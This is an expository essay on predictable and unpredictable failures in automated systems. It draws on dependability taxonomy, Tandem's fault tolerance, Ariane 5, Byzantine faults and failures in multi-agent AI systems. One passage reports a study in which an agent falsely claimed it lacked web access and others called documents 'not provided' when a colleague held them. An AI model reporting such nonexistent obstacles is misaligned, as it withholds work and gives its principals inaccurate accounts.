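# Predictable and unpredictable failures in automated systems, and what can be built from parts that fail

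## What makes a failure predictable

An automated system is a set of components (programs, machines, sensors, sometimes people) that carries out a task without a person directing each step. Every component fails sometimes, and engineers usually describe this with a failure rate, the share of occasions on which the component gets its job wrong. The rate doesn't show whether anyone can predict a failure or detect it when it happens. Two components with the same rate can differ so much in this respect that one is easy to build with and the other is hardly worth installing.

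Most of the vocabulary comes from dependable computing, the branch of computer engineering concerned with systems that people have to rely on. A joint committee of two professional bodies began work on the terms in 1980. That work led to the taxonomy that Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues published in 2004 as *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*.

### Faults, errors and failures

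Suppose a mail-order firm uses a program to price orders, and the programmer forgot the rule for customers who hold two discounts. The missing rule is a fault. It lies dormant until such a customer places an order and the program computes a wrong total. That total, held in memory, is an error. The program fails when it delivers the total and an invoice goes out. Avizienis and colleagues define a failure as an event in which the delivered service deviates from correct service, an error as the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault as the judged or supposed cause of an error.

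Many errors never become failures. A program may compute a wrong total, for example, but the customer may cancel or a later step may overwrite the total before anyone uses it. The number of faults in a program is therefore a poor guide to how often it will fail.

The sequence continues past the invoice. Randell (2004), in *Facing Up to Faults*, describes it as a repeating chain in which one component's failure is a fault for the next. That fault produces an error in the next component, which may produce another failure. The pricing program's failure puts a wrong figure into the accounts, which may then produce a wrong tax return.

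Randell says a system fails when another system judges its behaviour to be a failure, or could in principle have done so. The written specification is not enough to judge by, because a program can follow it exactly and still fail if it describes the job badly. People may then recognise the failure only from its consequences.

### Failure modes

A failure mode is the form a failure takes. Avizienis and colleagues classify failure modes from four viewpoints, which the pricing program can illustrate.

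| Viewpoint | Failure modes | In the pricing program |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | Content or timing | A wrong total, or a correct total that arrives after the invoice has gone |
| Detectability | Signalled or unsignalled | A warning comes with the wrong total, or the total looks like any other |
| Consistency | Consistent or inconsistent | The customer and the accounts department receive the same wrong total, or different ones |
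| Consequences | Minor to catastrophic | The firm loses a few cents, or sells its whole stock for nothing |

The last row ranges from minor failures, whose harm is about equal to the benefit of correct service, to catastrophic failures, whose harm is orders of magnitude greater than that benefit or beyond comparison. Engineers also call inconsistent failures Byzantine. They call failures arbitrary when a component may fail in any way, including inconsistently.

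The word "silent" can mislead because it has two meanings. In the sense that matters most for automation, a silent failure is a wrong output delivered with no sign that it is wrong. Avizienis and colleagues would classify that as an unsignalled content failure, and they use "silent" for a component that delivers no output at all.

Warnings have failure modes of their own: a detector can raise a false alarm, or it can miss a real failure.

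### Four meanings of "predictable"

In *Dependability and its Threats*, Avizienis, Laprie and Randell divide dependability into availability, reliability, safety, integrity and maintainability. Predictability is not one of these attributes, but it appears when they compare dependability with similar concepts. They describe the goal of "high confidence" as a system whose behaviour has well understood and predictable consequences. That description covers several kinds of knowledge, and it is possible to have one without the others.

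Someone may know the failure rate. The firm's records show that the program misprices about one order in a hundred, so the firm can set money aside for refunds.

A failure can be predictable because someone knows which inputs cause it. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) illustrates this with six imaginary driving systems that have the same average performance, 62.5%. One does worse as roads get more winding, another does worse as fog gets thicker, and two depend on both conditions together. For the last two, the good and bad journeys are scattered across the combinations of bends and fog in no pattern that a simple formula could capture. A passenger about to set out into the mountains on a foggy day can't use the average to predict how the journey will go, but knowing which system is driving helps a good deal. The paper uses the term "validity envelope" for the conditions under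 which an observer can predict that a system will work, and notes that a system that is far from robust can still be useful inside its envelope.

Someone may know what form a failure will take without knowing when or where it will happen. If the pricing program's only error is to return a total of zero, a one-line test will stop every bad invoice. Engineers sometimes design systems to fail only in known ways. Avizienis and colleagues describe "fail-controlled" systems, which fail only in the modes listed in their specification. A fail-fast component, which either works correctly or stops and signals that it has stopped, is built on the same idea.

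Finally, the failure may announce itself. Nobody foresaw it, but an alarm goes off in time for somebody to act.

A workable definition is that a failure is predictable if its place, form or timing can be known well enough in advance, or if it is clear enough when it happens, for something else to guard against it. Knowing only the failure rate is not enough, because the rate doesn't identify which order a guard should stop.

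### Three components with the same failure rate

Suppose the firm can choose between three pricing programs, each of which fails on 100 of every 10,000 orders. Program A fails only on the 100 orders from customers with two discounts, and the firm knows this. Program B fails at random, but an alarm sounds each time. Program C fails at random without an alarm. A clerk can price an order correctly by hand for $5.

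With A, the firm sends the 100 double-discount orders to the clerk and pays $500. With B, it waits for the alarms and also pays $500. With C, no order looks more suspicious than any other, so the clerk must check all 10,000 to catch every failure, which costs $50,000. At that price the firm may as well do without the program. Checking only 5,000 orders does not help much, because it catches only about 50 of the 100 failures.

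If C failed on only 10 orders in 10,000, a tenth as many as before, a full guard would still cost $50,000, because the clerk would not know which ten would fail.

C can be a better choice than A if the firm leaves it unguarded and absorbs the losses. If a mispriced order costs $40, the original C loses $4,000 this way, far more than the $500 it costs to guard A, but the improved C loses only $400. Rare silent failures are then preferable to common predictable ones, because each failure does so little harm. If a failure costs $100,000, A is the better choice. Ten unguarded failures cost $1 million and checking everything costs $50,000, while guarding A still costs $500. Predictability is therefore worth most when failures are expensive relative to checks, while a buyer facing cheap failures mostly needs to know the failure rate.

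The example favors B by assuming that its alarm is perfect. Suppose instead that the alarm misses 5 of the 100 failures and sounds on 1 in 100 of the 9,900 good orders. The clerk now handles 95 real failures and 99 false alarms, for $970. B is still a bargain, but 5 of its failures are now silent, and those bad invoices go out unnoticed.

A and B also differ in timing. The firm can divert A's bad orders before the program processes them, but B's alarm sounds only after the program has produced a wrong total. The delay is harmless if the total then sits in a queue, but not if the program has already charged the customer's card. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* makes the same distinction between "anticipative" predictors, which run before the system does, and "reactive" ones, which inspect its output before anyone uses it.

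C's position also assumes that checking an order takes as much work as pricing it. If a quick test can distinguish a wrong total from a right one, checking all 10,000 may take almost no work. Silent failures are laborious to guard against when recognising a wrong answer takes about as much work as producing a right one.

### Repeatable failures and predictable ones

A deterministic program returns the same output every time it receives the same input in the same state, but its failures can still be unpredictable. A version of the pricing program might go wrong only on some intricate combination of customer number, stock level and time of day. Replaying a bad order under identical conditions would produce the same wrong total every time, but nobody could list the bad orders beforehand. For the firm, this program would behave just like C.

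Avizienis and colleagues call a fault "solid" if people can reproduce the conditions that activate it and "elusive" if they cannot do so systematically. They write that most of the design faults left in large and complex software are elusive, because rare combinations of the program's internal state and outside requests trigger them. Engineers therefore often struggle to reproduce a failure in their software, even though its instructions are deterministic.

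The mathematics in *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* helps to show what is going on. In the simplest case, let $v$ be 1 if the system succeeds on an input $x$ and 0 if it fails, and let $\hat p(x)$ be an observer's forecast of the probability of success. The unpredictability of the system, relative to a family $\mathcal{F}$ of forecasting methods, is the smallest average squared miss that any method in the family achieves:

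$$Q(\mathcal{F}) = \min_{\hat p \in \mathcal{F}} \; \mathbb{E}\left[(\hat p(x) - v)^2\right]$$

The unpredictability $Q$ depends on the choice of $\mathcal{F}$. If the family contains every computable function, $Q$ is zero for a deterministic system, because some function in the family reproduces its record exactly, though finding that function may be practically impossible. If the family is limited to what a real observer can find with the available methods and resources, $Q$ can stay well above zero even for a system with no randomness.

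The opposite case is a random process whose rate someone knows exactly. The paper's example is a biased coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The best possible forecast is 0.7 on every toss, and further study of the coin can't reduce its average squared error below $0.7 \times 0.3^2 + 0.3 \times 0.7^2 = 0.21$. Knowing the rate is still useful over many trials. If Program C fails independently on each order with a probability of 1%, the number of failures in a batch of 10,000 will fall between about 80 and 120 roughly 95 times in 100, so the firm can budget for refunds. For someone who faces a single toss, the rate helps only in deciding whether to play.

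A low $Q$ does not always mean that a guard can do its job easily. For Program C, a constant forecast of 99% success gives $0.99 \times 0.01 = 0.0099$, which looks far more predictable than the coin's 0.21. The score is low only because failures are rare, and the forecast does not single out any order for the clerk. A system that fails every time scores even better, at zero. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges this last case, so it proposes trading predictability off against performance instead of pursuing predictability alone.

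Repeatability and predictability are therefore different properties. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) makes a similar distinction, using "consistency" to mean that a system behaves the same way over several runs under identical conditions, and "predictability" to mean that it can recognise when it is likely to fail. Repeatability is mostly useful after a failure, when an engineer wants to reproduce it and find the fault. It can also hide a failure, because a deterministic program that gets an order's total wrong will give the same wrong total when run again, whereas a program that errs at random will often give a different one.

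### Predictable to whom

Processor makers publish lists of "errata", design faults discovered after production had begun, and Avizienis and colleagues note that these lists typically grow throughout a processor's life. An engineer who has read the latest list can work around the faults on it, but the same failures in the same chip will surprise a customer who has never heard of the list.

For a user study in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021), researchers planted failure conditions in AI players of a combat game. One rule made the AI stop attacking whenever an enemy stood in the bottom-left quadrant and the participant had an odd number of Marines. The researchers knew the rule exactly, but participants had to work it out. Those who did could position their own units to draw enemies out of that quadrant and keep using an AI that would otherwise have failed.

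Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, call the line between the cases a system gets right and the cases it gets wrong its "error boundary". In experiments, they found that the boundary's simplicity and randomness both affect how well people learn where the system fails, and how well person and system then perform together.

A user's knowledge of a system can also go out of date. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) represents this knowledge as a function that marks each input according to whether the user trusts the system to get it right, and studies how to update a system without upsetting those expectations. Suppose an update halves Program A's failures to 50 but scatters them outside the double-discount group. The clerk keeps repricing 100 orders that no longer need it, while 50 silent failures go uncorrected. Although the program is more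 accurate, the firm is worse off until somebody revises the list.

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested whether people avoid an AI tool whose failures look strange to them, such as errors on easy tasks. The 577 American adults in the study watched a tool attempt ten diagrams and make one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. They then bid for the chance to use the tool on a task that paid $0.50 if it succeeded. Average bids fell from $0.27 to $0.24 to $0.21 as errors increased. Bids averaged $0.23 after errors on easy diagrams and $0.25 after errors on hard ones. The researchers had expected errors on easy diagrams to put people off more, but this difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

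Anthis and colleagues suggest that it matters both whether a tool's failures fit what the user expected beforehand and how clearly the user can see the pattern. People rely on calculators without hesitation, even though calculators are nothing like people. Both patterns in this experiment were easy to spot because the errors were at one end of the difficulty range. The result is some evidence that people can tolerate odd failures once they see the pattern, but it does not show how they would treat failures with no pattern.

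Whether a failure is predictable therefore always depends on the observer and on the guard, meaning whatever person, program or procedure acts on the warning. A warning that no guard receives, or that arrives too late to act on, does not make the failure predictable in the useful sense.

### Trust

Psychologists and engineers use the word "trust" for different things. Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of research on how people use automated systems, defines it as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is the behaviour that may or may not follow. Avizienis and colleagues define trust as "accepted dependence", where one system depends on another to the extent that the other's failures would affect it. The acceptance may be written into a contract, unthinking, or even unwilling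 if there is no alternative. By this second definition, a missing guard is a measure of trust, so a firm that installs Program C and checks nothing trusts it a great deal, whether or not anyone there decided to.

Neither the attitude nor the acceptance has to be well founded. Lee and See describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. They also describe paper mill operators who rejected automatic controllers and lost much of their benefit. A designer should aim for trust in the sense of the older definition of dependability, as reliance that someone can justifiably place on a service. The justification covers the component together with its guards, for a particular job.

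A component that often fails can still deserve trust if its failures are predictable. If the pricing program got one order in five wrong, and those were always the orders from abroad, the firm could send foreign orders to the clerk and rely on the program completely for the rest. People seem to reason roughly this way. In the experiments that Lee and See review, a small fault with unpredictable results damaged trust more than a large fault that produced a constant error, and people kept relying on faulty automation when they knew about the fault beforehand.

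It is less certain whether designers should give up capability to get this kind of predictability. Lee and See think that simpler, less capable automation may sometimes work better than more capable automation that its operators cannot understand, and *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* suggests that something similar may be true of AI teammates. Lee and See list the trade-off among the questions that still need research.

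## Why joining components requires knowing how they fail

The mail-order firm's pricing program sends its totals to an invoicing program, which passes them to the accounts, so a wrong total can spread from one to the next, as in Randell's chain. Each added component is another place where a wrong value can enter, so a system can be unreliable even when each of its components is reliable.

### Success along a chain

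Suppose a task takes $n$ steps, each step succeeds with probability $p$ regardless of what happens in the others, and the result is right only if every step is right. Two steps both succeed with probability $p \times p$, three with $p \times p \times p$, and so on:

$$P(\text{all } n \text{ steps succeed}) = p^n$$

If each step succeeds 99% of the time, a chain of 10 steps succeeds 90.4% of the time and a chain of 100 steps only 36.6% of the time. A chain of 1,000 steps succeeds about once in 23,000 runs. To make a 100-step chain succeed 99% of the time by improving the components alone, a builder would have to cut each step's failure rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,000.

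In *From Determinism to Delegation*, Alenezi (2026) applies the formula to AI agents, programs in which an AI model plans and carries out a task over many steps. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, the chance of completing 20 steps is 36%. Correlated errors can raise this figure, although Alenezi calls it an upper bound because real errors are often correlated and can cascade. For example, if a system works perfectly on 99 days in 100 and gets everything wrong on the other day, each step succeeds 99% of the time and so does the whole chain, however long it is. Cascades don't lower the figure, provided that $p$ is the success rate of a step with correct inputs, because the chain has already failed by the time an error spreads.

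### Adding a check and a retry

Now put a check after each step, and run the step again whenever the check finds a failure. Let $q = 1 - p$ be the failure rate and let $c$ be the detection coverage, the share of failures that the check catches. An attempt is right with probability $1-q$. It is wrong and slips past the check with probability $q(1-c)$. With probability $qc$ it is wrong and the check catches it, and the step starts afresh. If $s$ is the probability that the step eventually passes on a wrong result, then

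$$s = q(1-c) + qc \cdot s \quad\Rightarrow\quad s = \frac{q(1-c)}{1-qc}$$

With $q = 0.01$ and $c = 0.99$, $s$ is about 1 in 9,900, and a chain of 100 steps succeeds about 99% of the time. The retries cost almost nothing, since 100 steps take 101 attempts on average. What matters is how much the check catches:

| Detection coverage | Success over 100 steps |
|---|---|
| No check | 36.6% |
| 50% | 60.4% |
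| 90% | 90.4% |
| 99% | 99.0% |

The formula can also be used to compare frequent failures that a check can catch with rarer ones that it can't. A component that fails on 5% of attempts, with a check that catches 99% of those failures, completes 100 steps successfully 94.9% of the time. A component that fails on only 0.1% of attempts, but always silently, does so 90.5% of the time. The first is the better one to build with even though it fails fifty times as often. The silent component becomes the better choice once its failure rate drops below about 1 in 1,900.

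### When the assumptions fail

The derivation assumes that a retry fails independently of the first attempt. Suppose instead that every failure recurs, because the same input always triggers the same fault, and that the system stops when the check catches one. The chain of 100 steps then succeeds 36.6% of the time, the same as without the check. But the check reduces the share of runs that end in an unnoticed wrong result from 63.4% to 0.4%, with 63.0% of runs now stopping with a warning instead.

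Unlimited retries are dangerous here. If the check misses errors at random, the chance that it accepts a wrong answer grows each time the step repeats that answer. With 99% coverage, a wrong answer repeated 100 times has a 63% chance of being accepted at least once. A builder who suspects that failures recur should therefore limit the number of retries.

The derivation also assumes that the check never rejects a good result. Random false alarms barely reduce accuracy. If the check rejects one good result in ten at random, the 100 steps take about 112 attempts instead of 101, and the chain still succeeds 98.9% of the time. False alarms that recur on every retry are much worse. If the check always rejects the same 1% of good results, 63% of runs will get stuck on a correct step.

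Finally, the formula counts a run as failed as soon as one step passes on a wrong result, but later steps sometimes overwrite or correct it. If they did so half the time, the unchecked chain would succeed 60.6% of the time, so $p^n$ can underestimate the success rate of systems that tolerate small errors. It can also overestimate the success rate when steps have side effects. For example, rerunning a step that has already charged a customer's card charges it a second time, unless the system can undo the first charge.

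### What Tandem's failures looked like

How often a retry works is an empirical question, and *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?* (Gray, 1985) provides some data. Gray worked for Tandem Computers, which sold machines designed to keep running when parts failed. Over seven months, customers with more than 2,000 Tandem systems reported 166 system failures, or one for every 7.8 years of operation. Gray thought customers reported only about half of all failures, so the actual rate would be one every 3.8 years. Conventional systems of the time failed every week or two.

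About a third of the failures came from new products with recurring problems. Gray removed those and the failures of discs that had no duplicate, which left 107 to classify. The shares add up to slightly more than 100%, as they do in his table.

| Cause | Share of failures | Mean time between failures |
|---|---|---|
| Administration (maintenance, operation, configuration) | 42% | 31 years |
| Software | 25% | 50 years |
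| Hardware | 18% | 73 years |
| Environment (power, communications, fire, flood) | 14% | 87 years |
| Unknown | 3% | |

Gray calculated from the parts' known failure rates that about 50,000 hardware faults had occurred in these systems, so the hardware was not especially good. Yet fewer than one in a thousand of those faults had interrupted service. These are a company's figures about its own products, and Gray acknowledges that customers had reason not to report their own mistakes. But the gap between 50,000 faults and a few dozen interruptions is too large for under-reporting to explain.

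Gray attributes the reliability of Tandem's computers to the way the parts were joined. Engineers divided the system into modules and made each one fail-fast, meaning that it either worked correctly or stopped. A module had to signal its failure or send a regular "I am alive" message, so the others could detect within seconds that it had stopped, and a spare took over. Discs worked in pairs that held the same data. A single disc might fail once a year, but data would be lost only if the second disc failed during the day or less it took to replace the first. On Gray's figures, that should happen only once in centuries. This arrangement works only if the system can detect that a disc has failed. If a disc returned wrong data with no warning, the computer would have two conflicting copies and no way to tell which was right.

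Gray divided software faults into Bohrbugs, which recur on a retry, and Heisenbugs, which vanish. He expected thorough testing to remove most Bohrbugs before a product shipped. Most of the remaining faults would need a rare coincidence, such as a device error at the wrong moment, and a retry would run under slightly different conditions. Bohrbugs and Heisenbugs closely resemble the "solid" and "elusive" faults in Avizienis and colleagues' taxonomy.

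To test this, Gray read the error logs of one program, the spooler, on several dozen systems. When a spooler process detected a fault, it stopped and a backup process retried the operation. Gray counted the fault as a Bohrbug if the backup also failed, which happened for only one of 132 faults.

At that rate, retries would work almost as well as the formula assumes. In the chain of 100 steps with a 1% failure rate, fewer than one run in a hundred would get stuck on a recurring fault. But the sample covers only one program, and the logs contain only the faults that the processes detected, so we can't tell from them how many wrong results went unnoticed. Gray also cites a study of IBM's MVS operating system in which recovery routines kept the system running after 76% of the software faults they handled. If the other 24% were all recurring faults, about one run in five would get stuck. Retries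 probably worked well on mature software in 1985, but a builder shouldn't assume the figure of 1 in 132 holds for another system without measuring.

### Two copies or twenty thousand

Gray contrasts Tandem's designs with the lectures published as *Probabilistic Logics* (1952), in which the mathematician John von Neumann showed how to build a reliable machine from components that make random errors without signalling them. He replaced every wire with a bundle of $N$ wires carrying the same signal, and every component with $3N$ components. A third of these performed the original component's operation, and the rest repeatedly brought a bundle that was mostly on closer to all on, or one that was mostly off closer to all off. A bundle with at least 93% of its wires on meant yes, one with at most 7% on meant no, and anything in between counted as a malfunction.

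Von Neumann calculated how often operations would malfunction if components erred once in 200 operations. The rate is about 3% with bundles of 1,000 wires, and two or three in ten billion with bundles of 10,000. A computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes would need bundles of 14,000 wires to run for eight hours between errors, and across all his examples the required bundle size was roughly 20,000. If components err on more than 1.07% of operations, larger bundles cannot make the risk of malfunction arbitrarily low.

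Tandem needed only two copies, which Gray attributes to modularity combined with fail-fast design, though he grants that von Neumann had worse components in mind. In von Neumann's model, a failure in any bundle brought down the whole machine, whereas a failed Tandem module stopped without affecting the others.

A disc that breaks once a year is also far more reliable than a component that errs once in 200 operations, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of knowing which parts have failed. If each of von Neumann's components signalled whenever it erred, the machine could use any copy that had not signalled. Two copies would err together once in 40,000 operations, and six copies once in 64 trillion. The eight-hour computer could tolerate one malfunction in about 14 trillion operations, so six copies would be enough, instead of 14,000. This calculation favours fail-fast design, because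 it assumes independent errors, perfect signals and a perfect switch for choosing among the copies, while von Neumann assumed no perfect parts. Even so, it suggests that much of the saving comes from knowing which copies are wrong.

### Contracts

A builder can use two copies of a component instead of thousands only if the supplier has promised that the component will stop when it fails. Software engineers call this kind of promise a contract. Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), in *Design by Contract*, argue that every reusable piece of software should have one. A contract contains preconditions, which the user of the component must meet, postconditions, which the component must then meet, and invariants, which must stay true throughout.

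The contract for the pricing program might read, "Given an order with valid product codes and no more than 1,000 items, the program returns the correct total within one second." This covers normal service, but a builder who wants to connect the program to something else also needs a clause on what happens otherwise. If the clause reads "or it returns an error code and changes nothing", the builder can send rejected orders to a clerk. If it reads "or it returns a total that is too low", a clerk can review suspiciously small totals. If it gives only a failure rate, the builder can't tell which totals to review, which is the same problem the firm had with Program C.

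The preconditions matter just as much, because a statement about failure modes holds only under the conditions that its author had in mind.

### Ariane 5 flight 501

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight. Press reports put the loss at half a billion dollars. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the breakup to a component whose design, including the software, was almost the same as on Ariane 4.

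The component was the inertial reference system, which measures how the rocket is oriented and moving. The rocket carried two, with identical hardware and software, so that the main computer could switch to one if the other failed. Part of their software aligned the sensors before lift-off. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight so that the countdown could restart quickly after a last-moment halt. On Ariane 5 it served no purpose after lift-off, but the engineers kept it so that both rockets would use the same software.

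The alignment software converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, a format that can't hold anything above 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the number became too large. The backup unit shut down, and about 0.05 seconds later the active unit shut down for the same reason. The active unit sent diagnostic data that the main computer read as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened, and aerodynamic forces tore the rocket apart.

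As specified, both units responded to the error by reporting the failure, storing its details and stopping the processor. This fail-fast behaviour worked well for Gray's modules, but it is useful only when something else can take over. The Ariane engineers had chosen it for random hardware failures, where one unit breaks and its twin stays healthy, but a design error affects both at once. Gray had warned of this weakness in paired programs that execute the same instructions in step, since both run into any programming bug together. The Inquiry Board observed that the shutdown had switched off two healthy units, and it recommended that no sensor should ever stop sending its best estimate.

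The engineers had looked for this kind of error and identified seven variables that might overflow. They protected four and left three unprotected to keep the processor's load below 80%. They believed that physical limits or a wide safety margin would keep those three from overflowing, and on Ariane 4's trajectory this was true of the one that later failed. But the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, which also didn't state the unit's limits.

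Jézéquel and Meyer call this a reuse specification error. They argue that if the code had carried an explicit precondition on the size of the number, any competent review team would have compared it with the new trajectory, and the crash would probably not have happened. Garlington (1997) doubts this in *Critique of "Put it in the contract"*, because the engineers considered an overflow improbable and so might never have written the precondition. It is also harder to write correctly than it looks. Jézéquel and Meyer's sample precondition applies to a number that is already an integer, but the error occurred earlier, during the conversion to an integer. Their sample also accepts any negative number, however large. Reviewers at the unit's supplier also didn't have the trajectory to compare a precondition with. Jézéquel later replied that his and Meyer's paper was much less ambitious than Garlington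 had taken it to be.

Garlington is persuasive about the difficulty, but his last point strengthens the case for contracts in a broader sense. Someone had to compare the unit's limit with the rocket's trajectory, and neither document contained the information needed to do that. The Inquiry Board thought that declaring such limits should be mandatory for every mission-critical device, and it asked for trajectory data in future specifications. The people who join the parts need to read the limit, and that matters more than whether it is written in program code or plain English.

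### The argument, and whether a final check answers it

The reasoning behind all this runs as follows:

1. A builder cannot inspect every component in full.
2. The builder therefore relies on what the supplier states about each component's behaviour.
3. The builder can guard only against failures that somebody has described.
4. A failure that nobody has described therefore passes into the rest of the system.

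The first premise is hard to dispute. Tandem supplied about 4 million lines of code, and Gray guessed that one fault per thousand lines survived all its reviews and tests. The second follows for anyone who buys components, although builders can also run their own tests. The third is the weakest, because a guard doesn't always need a description of the failure. For example, someone who asks a program for the factors of a large number can check them by multiplying them together, without knowing how the program works or fails.

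A builder may be able to ignore the parts and check only the final result. Suppose the 100-step chain is checked only at the end, again with 99% coverage, and the whole chain reruns whenever the check rejects a result. About 98.3% of the results that pass will be right, almost as good as the 99.0% from checking every step. The work rises from 101 steps to about 270, which may be worthwhile if it saves the builder from having to study the components.

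At 1,000 steps, checking only the final result stops working. The chain produces about 23,000 wrong results for every right one, and the check passes 1% of the wrong ones, or about 230, so more than 99% of the results that pass are wrong. Checking each step would still give a right result 90.4% of the time. A final check needs to be far better than a check on a single step, because far more of the results it checks are wrong.

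A final check is enough when right answers are easy to recognise, wrong results don't greatly outnumber right ones, a new run has a real chance of turning out differently, and nothing irreversible happens before the check. On flight 501, a perfect check on the steering commands would have found the error but could not have saved the rocket, because both sources of correct data were already lost. The Inquiry Board concluded that simulating the whole flight on the ground with the real units could have exposed the fault, even though nobody had described it beforehand. The project had planned such a simulation, but in 1992 it decided to replace the units with software models, partly because the units had already qualified on their own.

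The conclusion should therefore be weaker: a builder needs either to know how the components fail or to have a good way of recognising wrong results in time and without using too many resources. Such a method is harder to find when chains are long or actions can't be undone.

### Boundaries between AI components

Even a complete list of each component's failures would not cover accidents that arise from interactions between components. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), a paper on the place of human judgment in autonomous AI systems, notes that these accidents can happen even when every component works as designed, and concludes that checking the components can't replace checking the system.

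Many AI products now combine several components. In a common design, a retriever searches a collection of documents and a language model writes an answer from the ones it finds. *Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) describes a company that used such a system. To compare texts, a retriever converts them into lists of numbers, and similar texts should get similar numbers. A scheduled job switched the documents to a new conversion method but left users' questions on the old one, so the comparison lost most of its meaning. The retriever kept returning the usual number of documents, most of them irrelevant, and the model wrote fluent answers from them. An investigation began nine days later, after a user complained. The system depended on documents and questions being converted by the same method, but it had no check for this.

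The case is one of 150 incidents that Paul and Nandy classified. In 51% of them, the system kept producing wrong outputs while passing every health check. Such failures took an average of 4.2 days to detect, compared with 12 minutes for crashes. Ninety-seven of the incidents came from public reports and issue trackers of open-source projects, and a few companies supplied the other 53 anonymously. Paul and Nandy included only incidents that involved at least two interacting AI components, had a documented cause, and either affected users or alerted the engineer on duty. The collection therefore can't show how often such systems fail, or whether failures at boundaries outnumber failures inside a single component. Silent failures that nobody noticed are missing, so the true average delay is probably longer.

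A developer surveyed for *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) distinguished outputs that break the expected format from outputs that have a valid format but the wrong content. The next component usually rejects the first kind but accepts the second, because conventional software interfaces mostly check format. This helps to explain the delay. Paul and Nandy found outputs of the second kind in 22% of their incidents.

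Cemri and colleagues (2025), whose results *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) summarises, examined seven software frameworks for teams of AI agents on more than 200 tasks. In one breakdown, about 42% of the failures came from the design of the system, such as unclear roles, and 37% from misalignment between agents, such as lost information or conflicting assumptions. The rest involved problems with checking the work or stopping at the right time. These percentages are shares of the failures, so they don't show how often a team fails. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) doesn't show this either, because it sampled only discussions between agents that had ended in a wrong answer.

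*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that work for different people or organisations and can't see each other's files. In more than 2,500 recorded runs, the researchers found no case of an agent going back to a source to check another agent's factual claim, though agents did sometimes repeat a calculation. One agent reported that it had no web access because its browser tool was off, although it could have fetched pages another way. The other agents accepted this and stopped asking. In other runs, agents reported documents as "not provided" when a colleague they had never contacted had them. The researchers wrote the scenarios themselves and tagged events largely by automated means, so the frequencies may not carry over to commercial use, but the complete absence of source checks across several current models is still striking.

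Unless somebody built in a check, detection coverage in the chain formula was close to zero for factual claims passed between these agents. Shekkizhar and colleagues conclude that such a system is only as reliable as its least reliable member. If the task needs every member to be right and their errors are independent, the system is less reliable than that, because the success rates multiply. Ten agents that are each right 95% of the time would all be right only about 60% of the time.

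Builders can add the missing checks. Paul and Nandy built a test system of six components, introduced faults, and measured what different guards caught. Strict definitions of the data passing between components removed 92% of the failures caused by mismatched formats and types. Checks on the quality of intermediate results, such as whether the retrieved documents resembled the question, caught 73% of silent failures. If each step fails 1% of the time, catching 73% of failures would raise the success rate of a 100-step chain from 36.6% to about 76%. That may be optimistic for a new system, because the researchers tested the guards only on faults from their own list of 23 failure modes, not on failures nobody had described.

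## What backup components can and cannot fix

After a check rejects a wrong result, the system still needs a right one, so builders often add a backup, a second unit that does the same job. This worked well for Gray's paired discs but failed badly for Ariane 5's paired navigation units. A backup's value depends on two assumptions: that a broken unit stops instead of giving wrong answers, and that the other unit doesn't break for the same reason.

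### Units that stop

A unit that crashes stops and produces nothing more. If units can fail only by crashing, a system needs $k+1$ of them to tolerate $k$ failures, because any unit still running is correct.

*Byzantine Generals in Action* (Schneider, 1984) defines a fail-stop processor as one that halts before the effects of an error are visible to other processors, lets the others detect that it has halted, and keeps part of its storage readable so that they can continue its work. A job that needs $N$ such processors can tolerate $f$ failures if it has $N+f$ of them.

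A backup can't easily detect that another unit has halted, because a slow unit can be silent too. *Matching Distributed System Models to Reality* (Powell, 2004) gives a condition for telling the two apart. Suppose the network never fails, a message takes at most $\Delta$ to arrive, and the other unit takes at most $\sigma$ to respond. If the backup sends a message and hears nothing for longer than $2\Delta + \sigma$, the other unit has failed. With limits of 10 milliseconds per message and 30 for the response, the backup can safely take over after 50 milliseconds. Without such limits, it can't be sure the other unit has failed, however long it waits. A backup pricing program that takes over too early might charge a customer's card while the original is charging it too.

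### Units that give different answers to different observers

A unit that fails arbitrarily may keep running and deliver wrong results. The usual remedy is to have several units compute the same thing and use the majority result. Outvoting $k$ wrong results takes $k+1$ right ones, so $2k+1$ units seem to be enough.

Redundant processors that work correctly will agree only if they start from the same input, which usually comes from a single component, such as a sensor. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) points out that a faulty sensor can give different values to different processors. Connecting all the processors to one wire doesn't solve this, because the sensor may produce a borderline voltage that some read as 0 and others as 1.

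"The Byzantine Generals Problem" uses a story about an army to describe the problem of reaching agreement when some components are faulty. A commander orders his lieutenants to attack or retreat, and anyone, including the commander, may be a traitor. All loyal lieutenants must follow the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he gave. The commander stands for a sensor, the lieutenants for processors, and a traitor for a faulty unit.

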